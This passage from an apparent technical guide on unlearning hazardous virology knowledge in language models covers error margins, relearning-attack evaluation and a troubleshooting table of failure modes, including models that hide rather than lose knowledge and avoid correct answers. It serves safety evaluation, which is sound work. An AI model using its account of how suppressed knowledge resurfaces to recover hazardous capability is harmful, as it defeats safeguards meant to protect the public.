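The benign loss is then 8 points, plus or minus 3.4. Treating the two scores as coming from different sets of questions would widen the margin to 5.9. If we ignore the much smaller uncertainty in the amount of hazard removed, the benign loss is between about 0.14 and 0.35 points per point of hazard removed.

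These margins reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Repeating the removal with different random seeds shows how much the outcome varies from run to run. Deeb and Roger's margin of 5.5 points, for example, is based only on the number of test questions, 157 in each of two runs. In ConceptGuard, Kale and Harris describe their results as averages over three seeds in one place and as single runs in another, so small differences between methods deserve little weight.

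In relearning tests, evaluators often report the best recovery among many settings, which makes sense because an attacker would also look for the best one. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to exceed the true recovery. The developer can choose the setting using half of the test questions, report the score on the other half, and do the same for the comparison models.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

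Several causes can produce the same symptom, so the table lists the likeliest ones to check first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Step to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring knowledge falls while general knowledge holds | The removed direction contains a benign concept, or the two directions overlap | Re-estimate the direction with more accurate benign labels, then try a slanted projection |
| Enhancement answers disappear, but hazardous answers without virology remain | The edit depends on virology being present | Add hazardous texts without virology and estimate the direction separately in each group |
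| Benign questions fail when they contain a hazardous term | The edit reacts to vocabulary | Add benign texts with those terms to the retain set |
| Multiple-choice accuracy stays high while free answers fail | The model has stopped producing the knowledge but still has it | Edit the weights that store the facts, and consider the token embeddings |
| Forgetting disappears when the wording changes | The forget texts are too uniform | Paraphrase the forget set and repeat the removal |
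| The hazardous score is clearly below chance | The model recognises the right answers and avoids them | Change the forget objective |
| Knowledge returns after training on independent facts | The edit hid the knowledge | Choose a different weight edit, or filter the data before training the next model |
| A probe detects the hazard, but the model cannot produce it in any test | A retained concept predicts the hazard | Probe again among texts with the same benign concepts before removing more |
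| All scores fall together | The edit is too strong, or the hazard and the benign abilities use the same weights | Weaken the edit and repeat the separability checks |
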